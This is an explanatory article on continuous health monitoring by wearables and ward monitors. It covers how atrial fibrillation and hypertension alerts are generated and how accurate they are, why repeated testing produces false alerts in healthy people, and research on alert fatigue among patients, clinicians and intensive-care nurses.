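# Surveillance stress and notification fatigue from continuous health monitoring by AI systems

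## How does continuous health monitoring turn a reading into an alert?

Continuous health monitoring measures the body automatically, either constantly or at short intervals. Smartwatches, smart rings, skin patches, glucose sensors and hospital ward monitors record such things as pulse, heart rhythm, breathing, movement and blood sugar. They produce more readings than anyone could review, so software sorts through them and occasionally sends an unrequested message, called an alert, about a fast pulse, an irregular rhythm or a month of high blood pressure.

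Health-monitoring devices are already common in the United States. In *What's your score?*, a December 2025 survey of 8,000 US adults by the digital-health investment and advisory firm Rock Health, 57 percent owned a wearable (a watch or ring) or another connected device such as a blood pressure cuff. Forty-six percent owned a wearable, up from 13 percent in 2015, and 83 percent of those owners wore it at least five days a week. Sixty-three percent of the wearable owners had an Apple device, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A look at wearable adoption trends and who's using 'smart' devices*. Older adults are less likely to own a smartwatch, although they have more of the illnesses that the alerts are meant to catch. Pew Research Center's *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch* (2026) puts ownership at 44 percent among adults under 50 and 24 percent among those 65 and over.

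### One irregular pulse, start to finish

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. In *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that 59.7 million people worldwide have AF and that about a third of cases are subclinical, meaning that they cause no obvious symptoms. A 70-year-old woman might go into AF on Tuesday afternoon and come out of it by supper without feeling anything, and the heart tracing her doctor takes on Friday would be normal. A watch might catch the Tuesday episode because she is wearing it at the time.

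Apple's irregular-pulse alert, described in a technical paper (Apple, 2020), uses photoplethysmography, or PPG. Green lights on the back of the watch shine into the skin, and light-sensitive diodes measure the light reflected back, which varies as each heartbeat pushes blood through the wrist. Every two to four hours, the watch uses PPG to make a tachogram, a plot of the time between heartbeats.

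Movement spoils the signal, so the watch takes a tachogram only when the wearer is still enough, which leaves gaps between readings. In *Leveraging Apple Watch for Cardiovascular Care*, an American College of Cardiology guide that Apple helped to fund, O’Quinn, Desai and colleagues list the belief that the watch will detect every episode of AF as a common misperception. They don't regard checks every two hours as continuous monitoring, although such checks are continuous in the broader sense of automatic measurement at intervals. If the woman's AF starts and stops between two usable readings, the watch has no record of it.

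An algorithm, whose details Apple does not disclose, then classifies each tachogram as irregular or not. After one irregular tachogram, the watch takes readings more often, up to one every 15 minutes. It sends an alert only if five out of six consecutive tachograms are irregular within 48 hours, and two regular ones before that point reset the count. The alert can therefore come no sooner than about an hour after the first irregular reading.

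The woman's watch now shows a message that her rhythm may be irregular. She can open the electrocardiogram (ECG) app and hold a finger on the watch's crown for 30 seconds, which closes an electrical circuit from fingertip to wrist. The ECG records the heart's electrical activity directly. Chen and colleagues explain that this matters because doctors recognise AF partly by the absence of the P wave, the small electrical bump before each normal beat. An optical sensor cannot detect the P wave, so harmless extra beats can look like AF. The app classifies the recording as normal rhythm, AF, high or low heart rate, or inconclusive, and newer versions add a class for poor recordings.

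Even then she has no diagnosis. O'Quinn and colleagues advise a standard 12-lead ECG if the abnormal rhythm is probably still present, or a monitor worn for days if it comes and goes. If either shows AF, clinicians may order blood tests and a heart scan and consider anticoagulants.

A normal result doesn't prove the alert wrong either, because the irregular rhythm may have stopped before the test. In the Apple Heart Study, which had no comparison group, 226 watch wearers wore an ECG patch for about a week after receiving an irregular-pulse alert. The patch found AF in 94 of them (42 percent). While wearing the patch, 57 people got another alert, which could be compared directly with the patch recording. The patch showed AF in 45 of the 57 (79 percent), and AF or another clinically relevant rhythm problem in all but one. Neither percentage is a fair measure of the first alerts' accuracy, because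 the people alerted twice probably had more AF to begin with, and the patch could not detect a rhythm that ended before it was put on.

Most wearers never get this message. Chen and colleagues report that it reached 0.52 percent of 419,297 people in the Apple study, 0.23 percent of 187,912 in a Huawei study and 1.0 percent of 455,699 in a Fitbit study. Participants' average age was between 35 and 47, which is young for AF. Makers also differ in how often they check. Withings, for example, tells customers in *Irregular heart rhythm detected* that its watch analyses the pulse signal every 10 minutes.

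Readings from other sensors go through the same kind of steps. The comparison below draws on Chen and colleagues, who focused on AF, so most of the weak points it lists concern detecting AF.

| Sensor | What it measures | Where it sits | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optical (PPG) | Blood volume under the skin | Watches, rings | Movement; no P wave |
| Brief ECG | The heart's electrical activity, for about 30 seconds | Watches, handheld pads | The user has to start it |
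| Patch ECG | The same, for 1 to 30 days | Chest | Skin irritation; needs a prescription |
| Textile electrodes | ECG and breathing | Clothing | Noise during vigorous movement; little testing |
| Radar | Tiny movements of the chest wall | In the room, without contact | Mostly still at the research stage |

Watches and rings usually also contain an accelerometer, which measures movement. In this process, the software uses those measurements mainly to identify which stretches of pulse signal to discard.

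### Rules, baselines and trained models

Many alerts use a fixed threshold and involve no AI. Apple sends a heart-rate alert if the pulse is above 120 or below 40 beats per minute while the wearer appears to have been inactive for 10 minutes, and wearers can change these limits. Most alarms on continuous glucose monitors, skin sensors that estimate blood sugar every few minutes, work the same way, as do the basic high and low alarms on hospital bedside monitors.

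A monitor can compare each reading with a personal baseline, the person's own usual range for that measure, instead of applying the same fixed threshold to everyone. A sleeping pulse of 62 is normal for most people but clearly high for a runner who usually averages 45 overnight. The Apple Watch Series 12 uses a personal baseline for overnight heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats (Apple, 2026).

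AI enters the chain in three places, and the most established is classifying signals. Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature, introduced in September 2025, is a well-documented example. It estimates risk from an optical pulse signal, without measuring blood pressure. According to Apple (2025), the watch collects 60 seconds of this signal roughly every two hours and discards samples taken while the wearer was moving. A deep-learning model, which learned the general features of pulse signals from a large set of unlabelled recordings, reduces each sample to a set of characteristics. Simpler models, trained on people who also used a blood pressure cuff at home, turn those characteristics into a risk score. Finally, the software drops the scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days and compares the average with a simple threshold.

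Apple tested the feature on 1,863 adults with no earlier diagnosis of hypertension (chronic high blood pressure), using home cuff readings as the reference. By the cuff, 585 had hypertension and 1,278 did not. Three basic terms come straight out of the counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. The watch flagged 241 of the 585, or 41 percent.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged. Here that was 1,179 of the 1,278, or 92 percent.
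- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts for which later checking confirms the condition. The watch alerted 241 people with hypertension and 99 without it, and 241 / (241 + 99) is 71 percent.

The 99 alerts were false, although 53 of them went to people whose blood pressure was elevated but below the hypertension range. Apple chose the threshold to keep false alerts down, and as a result the watch missed 344 of the 585 people with hypertension. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared the feature, it recorded the same share of correct alerts, 71 percent, for a group in which 31 percent had hypertension. In a group where hypertension is less common, that share would be lower. Apple's AF alert is far more sensitive. O'Quinn and colleagues report a sensitivity of 88 percent, measured against a continuous ECG patch.

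The second use of AI is prediction, which is less settled. Sarwar (2026), in *The wearable on your wrist can predict blood pressure crisis events*, reported research from the American Heart Association in which consumer wearables helped to predict episodes of dangerously high blood pressure up to three days ahead. Such an alert would be hard to check, since a normal cuff reading today wouldn't rule out a crisis in the next few days. The third use is conversation, in which AI health assistants interpret a person's data and give advice based on it. iClarified (2026), in *Apple Unveils Redesigned Health App With Apple Intelligence, Watch Readiness Score*, reported that Apple would add AI-written insights to its Health app late in 2026.

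The newest products measure much more often than earlier ones. The Series 12 takes a background heart rate every five seconds, which Apple advertises as 60 times more frequent than before. It also combines activity, sleep and overnight readings into a readiness score from 0 to 10, with advice ranging from "Recover" to "Go For It". In November 2026 Samsung added detection of sleep apnea (repeated interruptions of breathing during sleep) to its Galaxy Ring. *Samsung Launches Upgraded Sleep Apnea Detection on Galaxy Ring and Watch* (Pennic, 2026) describes it as the first such feature on a smart ring to get FDA clearance.

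Taking more readings does not have to produce more alerts. Apple's hypertension and sleep apnea features each assess 30 days of data at a time, so each can alert a user at most about once a month, however often the sensor takes readings.

### Who gets the alert, and who has to act

When people buy a monitoring device for themselves, the alert goes to them, and they are responsible for responding. Apple's hypertension alert prompts the user to check the finding with a separate blood pressure cuff, according to Medical Economics' *The newest Apple Watch will flag possible hypertension, pending FDA clearance* (2025). Clinicians hear of the alert only if the wearer brings it up. In the Rock Health survey, 59 percent of wearable owners had discussed their data with a healthcare provider at least once. Data from wearables still reaches clinics mostly through conversation. Rock Health's experts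 reported that many health systems had not turned on the software links that would import it, and that fear of liability for a missed alert was one reason clinicians held back. Wearers can also expect too much of their devices. The American College of Cardiology (2025) warned that the Apple Watch's heart features cannot detect a heart attack.

A clinician who suspects a rhythm problem can prescribe a dedicated monitor. O’Quinn and colleagues list Holter monitors, worn for a day or two, adhesive patches for two to four weeks, and recorders under the skin that last two to six years. The recordings go to the clinic or a service working for it, and the clinician has to act on them. Glucose monitors split the work differently. The alarm at three in the morning is for the patient, who has to eat something, while the clinician may look at the trend weeks later. (These sensors have also drifted into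 the consumer market: only 53 percent of owners in the Rock Health survey reported a diabetes diagnosis.)

Arrangements are less clear when patients send recordings from their own watches to a clinic, and a recording sent to the wrong inbox delays care. O'Quinn and colleagues tell clinicians to agree beforehand who will receive the recordings and how long a reply may take, and to make sure patients call emergency services in a crisis rather than wait for an answer.

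In hospital, alerts go to nurses and doctors, who have to respond. The patient may hear the alarm but can usually do nothing about it. Hospital monitors are also gaining new alerts. In October 2026, Masimo announced FDA clearance for atrial fibrillation detection on its wearable monitor, the Radius VSM. The company claimed 97 percent sensitivity and 100 percent specificity, but EconoTimes' *Masimo Says FDA Cleared AFib Detection for Radius VSM Monitor* (2026) noted that the announcement left out the size of the study. A specificity of 100 percent in a study of 30 patients would be much weaker evidence than the same result in 3,000.

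### Tired of alerts, or tired of being watched

Continuous monitoring can wear on people in two ways that are easy to confuse. Alert fatigue, also called notification fatigue, is a decline in attention or response to alerts after a person has received many of them. A nurse who has silenced 40 false alarms by midnight may respond more slowly to the next one. Surveillance stress is strain from feeling watched or judged, whether by the monitor or by the people who receive its data. A patient wearing a chest patch may lie awake wondering how the clinic will interpret her restless night.

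Surveillance stress and notification fatigue can each occur without the other. The nurse is not being monitored, and a man whose watch shares no data may still mute it after the tenth buzz of the week. The patient with the patch has received no alerts, so reducing alerts would not help her.

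## Why does a healthy body set off so many alerts?

Healthy people get alerts because their bodies vary from day to day, sensors and software sometimes misread them, and monitors test them so often that even rare errors add up. Repetition is the easiest of these causes to underestimate. A test that gives a false alarm once in 700 readings can alert four in ten people who don't have the condition if they take it four times a day for three months.

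### Harmless variation and bad readings

A person's sleeping pulse rises after a late dinner or a few drinks, in a hot bedroom, or at the start of a mild cold. In each case the sensor has measured the pulse correctly and the wearer doesn't need a doctor. The designer of an alert based on a personal baseline has to set a threshold somewhere within this ordinary variation. If the normal range covers 95 percent of healthy days, a healthy person will fall outside it on one day in 20, or about 18 days a year, for a single measure.

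Fixed thresholds cause similar trouble for people whose readings are close to them. In the validation study for its hypertension alert, Apple set the cutoff at a home average of 130 for the upper blood pressure number or 80 for the lower one. The watch alerted 4.7 percent of people with normal pressure but 17.2 percent of those with elevated pressure, meaning an upper number in the 120s. An alert counts as false for a man who averages 128 and correct for one who averages 131, although their health hardly differs.

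Heart rhythms also have harmless irregularities. In *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure data*, Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues (2023) name two common causes of irregular-pulse alerts in people without atrial fibrillation. One is sinus arrhythmia, the normal quickening and slowing of the pulse with each breath. The other is premature beats, which start in the upper or lower chambers of the heart and which many healthy people have without noticing.

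Other alerts come from measurement error, where the reading or its interpretation is wrong. A wrist moves, a strap is loose, or someone puts a blood pressure cuff on over a sleeve. Software can also misread a good signal. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs in the Era of Smart Devices?* (Stump, Brügger and Badertscher, 2026) reproduces an ECG that a person with no symptoms recorded on a Samsung watch. The watch's software classified it as atrial fibrillation, but a doctor reviewing the same recording saw a normal rhythm with one premature beat.

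Random errors tend to cancel out over many readings, which is a good reason for Apple's hypertension feature to use a 30-day average. But averaging doesn't help the man at 128, because his true average is close to the threshold.

### How often an alert is right

The positive predictive value of an alert depends on the test's accuracy and also on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the condition:

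PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line counts the correct alerts. The bottom line counts all alerts, correct and false.

For Apple's hypertension alert, the FDA recorded a sensitivity of 41.2 percent and a specificity of 92.3 percent. Researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania applied Apple's results to a national health survey, in an analysis described in University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (2026). Among adults who didn't know of any blood pressure problem, they estimated that 14 percent of those under 30 and 45 percent of those aged 60 and over had hypertension. With those two prevalences, the formula gives:

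- Under 30: (0.412 × 0.14) / (0.412 × 0.14 + 0.077 × 0.86) = 0.058 / 0.124, or 47 percent.
- 60 and over: (0.412 × 0.45) / (0.412 × 0.45 + 0.077 × 0.55) = 0.185 / 0.228, or 81 percent.

It is easier to see what has happened with 1,000 people in each age group.

| Per 1,000 adults | Under 30 | 60 and over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have undiagnosed hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| Correct alerts | 58 | 185 |
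| False alerts | 66 | 42 |
| Cases the watch misses | 82 | 265 |

The watch and its error rates are the same in both columns. The younger group has more people without hypertension and fewer with it, so it gets more false alerts and fewer correct ones. An alert to a 25-year-old is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right. MedTech Dive reported that, across all US adults who could use the feature, about 69 percent of those alerted would have hypertension.

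Doctors sometimes make the same calculation with a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of disease. Lin (2026), in *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, gives a ratio of 5.35 for an alert from the watch. This raises odds of 14 to 86 to roughly 75 to 86, which is again a probability of 47 percent. In this calculation, an alert is equally strong evidence for everyone, but the probability of disease after an alert also depends on a person's odds before it.

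Getting no alert is also less reassuring for older people. According to University of Utah Health, someone who gets no alert still has a 10 percent chance of having hypertension if they are under 30, and a 34 percent chance if they are 60 or over.

These calculations assume that the watch is equally accurate at every age, which isn't quite true. The FDA summary shows higher sensitivity and lower specificity in people aged 60 and over, so the watch catches more of their hypertension but also gives more of them false alerts. Accounting for this would bring the 47 and 81 percent figures somewhat closer together, though the difference in prevalence would still matter most.

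### Many chances to be wrong

The formula covers one test taken once. A ring or watch might check ten measures every night, including pulse, breathing rate, skin temperature and blood oxygen. Suppose each has a normal range that covers 95 percent of healthy days, and the measures are independent, meaning that one being out of range doesn't change the chance that another is. The chance that all ten stay in range is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The other 40 percent of healthy days bring at least one flag, which is about 12 days in a 30-day month. With ranges that cover 99 percent of healthy days, the figure falls to about 10 percent, or three days a month, although wider ranges also miss more illness.

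In reality the measures aren't independent. A night of drinking raises the pulse, lowers heart rate variability and may warm the skin. If all ten measures were perfectly correlated, they would go out of range together, and only 5 percent of days would have any flags. For real devices, the share of days with a flag is probably between 5 and 40 percent. The average is half a flag per day in both cases, but correlation concentrates the flags on fewer days, so the wearer has more days without any and an occasional day with many.

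Readings are also correlated from one day to the next. If each day were independent, a wearer tracking one measure with a 95 percent range would have a 30 percent chance of at least one flag in a week. But a cold, a heatwave or a stretch of bad sleep lasts most of a week, so flags arrive in runs. Over a year, her readings still fall outside the range on 5 percent of healthy days, but fewer weeks contain a flag.

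Apple's hypertension alert shows how far actual results can depart from the simple calculation. If its errors were independent from month to month, 0.923^6, or 62 percent, of people without hypertension would get through six 30-day assessments without a false alert. The FDA summary also reports a longer study of 187 such people, in which 86.4 percent did. Most of those who got a false alert got it in the first month. The likely reason is that some people's pulse signals have a lasting resemblance to hypertension, while most other people's signals stay normal from month to month. The group was small, but even the lower end of the study's margin of error, 80 percent, is well above 62.

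Alerts may also lead people to measure more often, which can set off more alerts. *Accessibility and usage patterns of wearable devices among Chinese adults*, a study of people who owned a Huawei watch that measures blood pressure, found that 10.5 percent had received a hypertension risk alert. Up to a point, people who had received more alerts measured more often. The study can't show whether alerts worried people into measuring more or measuring more produced more alerts. If both happen, each false alert makes another more likely.

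### The Omron Heart Study

A Japanese study best illustrates repeated testing. In *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,820 people aged 60 and over who were taking medication for hypertension and had no known AF. Each received an Omron home blood pressure monitor that also records a 30-second ECG while the user touches its electrodes. They were told to take two recordings every morning and two every evening for three months. Because the user starts each recording, this isn't strictly continuous monitoring, but the same arithmetic applies, and it helps to know roughly how many recordings people made.

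When the software found a suspicious rhythm, a phone app showed "possible atrial fibrillation" and advised the user to see a doctor. In three months 1,700 people, or 45 percent, got at least one such alert. Three cardiologists later reviewed each flagged recording, and AF was confirmed in 220 people, or 13 percent of those alerted (the predictive value). The other 1,480 people alerted were 41 percent of the 3,600 participants without confirmed AF. In EQUAL, a randomised trial of smartwatch screening, the predictive value was 54 percent.

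A device can correctly clear more than 99.7 percent of recordings from people without AF and still send false alerts to 41 percent of those people over 90 days. If *f* is the chance that one recording from a person without AF sets off an alert, the chance of at least one false alert in *n* recordings is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Four recordings a day for 90 days is 360 recordings, so an *f* of about 0.15 percent gives 41 percent. If each morning or evening pair counts as a single test, there are 180 tests and *f* is about 0.29 percent.

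The 0.15 percent is best taken as a minimum. It assumes that everyone made every recording, that each error was independent of the one before, and that everyone was at equal risk, and probably none of these is quite true. People who skipped recordings had fewer chances of a false alert, so the real rate per recording would have to be higher to produce the same 41 percent. Unequal risk also makes the estimate too low, because a man with 30 false alerts is counted only once among the 1,480.

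Published tests of the technology suggest a higher error rate. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (2025) gives Omron's ECG-equipped blood pressure monitors a specificity of 86 to 96 percent, which means at least 4 percent of recordings from people without AF would set off an alert. Most of the Omron participants without AF went the full three months without a false alert, whereas 99 percent of participants would have had one within a month if those errors fell at random. The errors are probably concentrated in certain people, and the people in the earlier tests probably also had hearts that were harder for the software to read.

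Physical traits can cause repeated errors in the same person. Stump and colleagues cite a comparison of five devices in which software classified 17 to 26 percent of ECGs as inconclusive, although cardiologists could read nearly all of them. The difficult recordings tended to come from people with a weak electrical signal, two or more premature beats, or slow conduction through the heart. An inconclusive result is not a false alert, but the same features can cause both. These features also persist, so someone with frequent premature beats will have them in every recording.

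The number of alerts also depends on the device. In the Michigan study by Pastapur and colleagues, participants had both an Apple Watch and a different Omron blood pressure monitor. Over about four months in 2019, 97 of 2,615 people reported an irregular-rhythm alert, and 86 of them met the criteria for follow-up. Seventy-one of the 86 said the alert came only from the blood pressure monitor, and one said it came only from the watch. The researchers reached 76 people and found AF in five of them. AF may have come and gone in others before anyone checked, but a search of medical records three years later turned up only one more case. Participants had to report the alerts themselves, so the researchers probably didn't hear about all of them.

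### What people did about the alerts

Only 399 of the 1,700 people alerted in the Omron study, or 23.5 percent, said they had gone to a doctor or clinic within three months because of the alert. Among the 175 who gave a usable date, half had waited 28 days or more. Kakei and colleagues wanted to see what people would do on their own, so no one prompted them to seek care. The study office emailed participants every week about how many recordings they had made, and phoned those who had made none for three days. It had no system for phoning someone whose monitor had found possible AF, and it never passed on what the cardiologists concluded.

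Kakei and colleagues suggest that staying at home was partly a reasonable response to alerts that were mostly unconfirmed, especially for people who had only one alert. Participants responded more to stronger evidence. The odds of a visit were 2.2 times as high among people who got alerts on two consecutive days, and rose with the number of alerts on the first day.

Repetition is an imperfect guide, though, because a person with frequent premature beats can easily get two alerts in a row without having AF. Two in a row would be strong evidence only if false alerts were independent. Symptoms are a worse guide, since this kind of screening is meant to find AF that causes none. Yet people who felt no palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds of going to a doctor compared with those who did.

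The harm is visible among the 220 people with confirmed AF. A year after enrolling, 105 of them (47.7 percent) had no diagnosis from a doctor, according to the paper. That figure may be too high because it relies on questionnaires, and 44 of the 220 didn't return theirs at 12 months. But even if all 44 had received a diagnosis, 61 people (28 percent) would still have had none. They had seen the same message in the app as the 1,480 people whose AF nobody confirmed, and they couldn't tell which group they were in.

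In a newer trial, OMRON Healthcare is randomly assigning people to a blood pressure monitor with or without atrial fibrillation (AF) detection. Anyone whose monitor detects possible AF will get an ECG patch to check the result, rather than having to decide the next step themselves.

### Why the Apple Heart Study had so few alerts

False alerts to healthy people were much less of a problem in the Apple Heart Study. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reports that 0.52 percent of participants received an alert over a median of 117 days of monitoring. The monitoring period was longer than in the Omron study, but the share of people alerted was less than one-eightieth as large.

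Apple's participants were younger, which explains part of the difference. According to the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021), 3.2 percent of those aged 65 and over got an alert. That is a fairer comparison with Omron's 45 percent, which is still about 14 times as high. Omron's participants also had hypertension, which makes AF more likely, but cardiologists confirmed AF in only 6 percent of them, so real AF can't explain the gap.

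Much of what remains probably comes from the rule for sending an alert. Omron's app showed one after a single suspicious 30-second recording, while Apple's watch needs five irregular readings out of six. Fitbit used an even stricter rule in its own study, *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022). Its algorithm requires 11 irregular five-minute windows in a row, each overlapping the last, so the rhythm has to stay irregular for at least half an hour. It alerted 3.6 percent of participants aged 65 and over. Stricter rules also miss more cases, and during a week of ECG recording, the Fitbit algorithm caught about two-thirds of the people who had AF.

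Requiring several irregular readings before sending an alert removes fewer errors than one might expect. Perez and colleagues compared watch readings with simultaneous recordings from ECG patches. The patches showed atrial fibrillation during 71 percent of single irregular readings and 84 percent of full alerts, which require five irregular readings. If wrong readings occurred at random, five would almost never occur together, and nearly every alert would be right. The modest improvement suggests that wrong readings also come in runs, as they would in someone with frequent premature beats.

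The 84 percent looks hard to square with another result from the same study. Of 450 people who got an alert and later returned a usable patch, only 34 percent had AF on it. (The 79 and 42 percent given earlier come from Apple's technical paper, which covered a smaller group.) The two percentages answer different questions:

- The 84 percent answers "When the watch sends an alert, is the heart in AF at that moment?"
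- The 34 percent answers "If someone has had an alert, will AF show up in up to a week of recording that starts about 13 days later?"

A watch can correctly detect atrial fibrillation (AF) that a heart-monitoring patch worn later does not find. For example, a woman might go into AF for a few hours about once a month. Her watch catches an episode and alerts her. Two weeks later she wears a patch for seven days. The chance that another episode falls in that week is a little under one in four, so the patch will probably find nothing.

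Fitbit's results also suggest that the delay before the patch and the on-and-off nature of early AF explain more of the negative patch results than watch errors do. When Lubitz and colleagues checked alerts against simultaneous ECGs, 98.2 percent were correct, compared with 84 percent for Apple's. Yet a later patch found AF in 32.2 percent of the people alerted, almost the same as in Apple's study. If watch errors were the main cause, Fitbit's more accurate algorithm should have led to noticeably fewer negative results.

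The chance that a first Apple Watch alert is correct is probably between 34 and 84 percent. The lower figure excludes AF that had stopped by the time the patch was worn, and the higher one is weighted towards people with frequent AF. The 34 percent is more useful to a doctor whose patient had an alert last month, because it means about two in three patches will come back clear, including some from people who do have AF.

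Apple's participants were also more likely to act on an alert than Omron's. Perez and colleagues found that 57 percent of those who answered a survey 90 days after an alert had contacted a healthcare provider outside the study, and Stanford Medicine (2019) reported 76 percent when it counted the study's own doctors too. Apple's study offered a video visit with a doctor to everyone who got an alert, and about a third of them never answered the survey, so the difference doesn't show that people take rare alerts more seriously.

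## Why do people stop heeding alerts?

People may stop heeding alerts because they get used to them, they have too much else to do, or the alerts aren't worth acting on. Researchers often call all three "alert fatigue", but the explanations lead to different predictions.

Habituation means getting used to a repeated signal, as people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. If habituation is the cause, people should respond less as an alert repeats, even if it stays equally accurate. Changing the alert's sound or appearance should restore some of the response.

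The overload explanation is that people miss alerts because they have too much other work. If so, a doctor would miss more alerts on a busy day than on a quiet one, and would miss accurate alerts as well as inaccurate ones.

The remaining explanation is reasonable discounting. On this account, people act on an alert only when

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is true, *B* is the benefit of acting on a true one, and *C* is the cost of responding. Suppose an alert warns that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse needs five minutes to check, and suppose that catching a true case is worth an hour of her time with other patients. She breaks even when *p* is 5/60, or about 8 percent. If one alert in seven is true, the average check is worth 60/7, or 8.6 minutes, and she should go. If one in 25 is true, it is worth 2.4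 minutes, and she should stay where she is.

*B* counts only the benefit her check adds, so it can be too small to justify an hour of her time even when a life is at risk. If a doctor has already started antibiotics, *B* is close to zero, and even a perfectly accurate alert isn't worth walking over to check.

Discounting predicts that response depends on how accurate and useful an alert is, regardless of how often it repeats. It also predicts all-or-nothing behaviour: if nothing distinguishes one alert from the next, the nurse should check all of them at 9 percent and none at 7 percent. In practice the explanations overlap. Five minutes is harder to spare on a busy night, so overload can reduce responses by raising *C*.

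### False alarms in the laboratory

Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people respond less to alarms after false ones, a term associated with Shlomo Breznitz's work in the 1980s. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, measured the effect in 138 students, who worked on computer tasks while alarms went off, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students answered more of the alarms when more were true. The other 10 percent or so answered all or none.

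Matching is an odd strategy because it can lead to more wrong choices than answering every alarm. If 75 percent of alarms are true and they all look alike, a student who answers every one is right 75 percent of the time. A student who answers a random 75 percent is right only 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent, of the time. So Bliss's students took accuracy into account, but most of them didn't follow the formula.

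Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found more all-or-nothing behaviour. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm they could not check, which was true 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. A right choice gained as many points as a wrong one lost, so answering every alarm gained points overall only if more than half were true. By the second round, the students with the 10 percent alarm answered only about 16 percent of alarms, while those with the 70 and 90 percent alarms answered nearly all. But among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, only 16 sensibly ignored almost all of them. Another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

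Practice made the differences between the groups larger. Habituation alone would have lowered response in every group, including the ones with good alarms. But the two rounds together lasted less than half an hour, which may be too short for much habituation.

The later experiments let students check an alarm against other readings before deciding, and the cry-wolf effect mostly went away. This hardly changed when the check took about 14 seconds, nearly twice as long, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. But when another 60 students had three jobs to do at once, those whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time ignored most of them, while those whose alarms were true 30 percent of the time still ignored few. Overload seems to have made students more selective about which alarms to check, as we would expect if it works by making each check more of a burden.

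All of these students could quickly learn how accurate their alarm was, and Manzey and colleagues even showed them the figures. Outside the laboratory the differences are subtler. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people received recommendations to put down salt before icy weather. For some, 38 of 56 recommendations were false (68 percent), and for others, 29 of 45 (64 percent). The first group trusted the advice less and followed it somewhat less often. But their share of false recommendations was only slightly higher, and they also got more recommendations overall, so we can't separate the effect of poor accuracy from the effect of sheer number.

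### Computer reminders in the clinic

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) provides a better test with professionals. It uses three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City. Their software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for things like vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug warnings, so that rate could not fall much further.

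To look for habituation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders and the 46 clinicians who received them. If the clinicians had been getting used to the reminders, acceptance would have started high and then dropped, but it didn't. The simplest overload explanation also had little support, because clinicians who saw more patients in a year, or held more appointments, accepted about the same share of reminders as everyone else.

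Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept reminders for each additional one they received per appointment. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders would accept 14 percent with one more per appointment and about 10 percent with two more. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of these repeats.

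Ancker and colleagues count repeated alerts as a form of overload because sifting out useless alerts takes effort. Discounting explains the effect of repeats at least as well, because a doctor who has already decided against a test for a patient gains nothing from a second reminder, whether or not she is busy.

The study has some weaknesses. It compared clinicians with each other instead of following the same clinician through quiet and busy days, and appointments per year is a poor measure of how rushed each one was. It also counted a reminder as accepted only if the clinician clicked on it, so a doctor who closed the box and gave the vaccine anyway would count as having ignored it. Finally, clinicians who got more drug warnings per appointment accepted more of their reminders, which doesn't fit any of the explanations.

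Ancker and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an earlier study, in which alerts asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Habituation might explain the decline, but so might doctors learning that the alert did little for the patient in front of them.

People can ignore alerts without being fatigued by them. Hospital staff often describe something closer to discounting. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewees said they quickly dismissed messages that popped up as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. One said the alerts in their system were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, so they caused no fatigue.

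### Alarms at the bedside

Alarms are most frequent in intensive care. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including silent text messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two beds would hear about 187 in a 12-hour shift, or about one every four minutes.

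Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 percent of them false. A patient brushing his teeth can set off the most urgent kind, which keeps sounding until somebody silences it. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 93 percent were for episodes too short to need treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* puts the proportion of intensive-care alarms that call for an intervention at less than 23 percent.

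Given these numbers, it isn't surprising that nurses respond poorly. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses dealt effectively with 39 percent of alarms before they received new guidance. They answered the rest late, ignored them, or silenced or deactivated them without investigating the cause.

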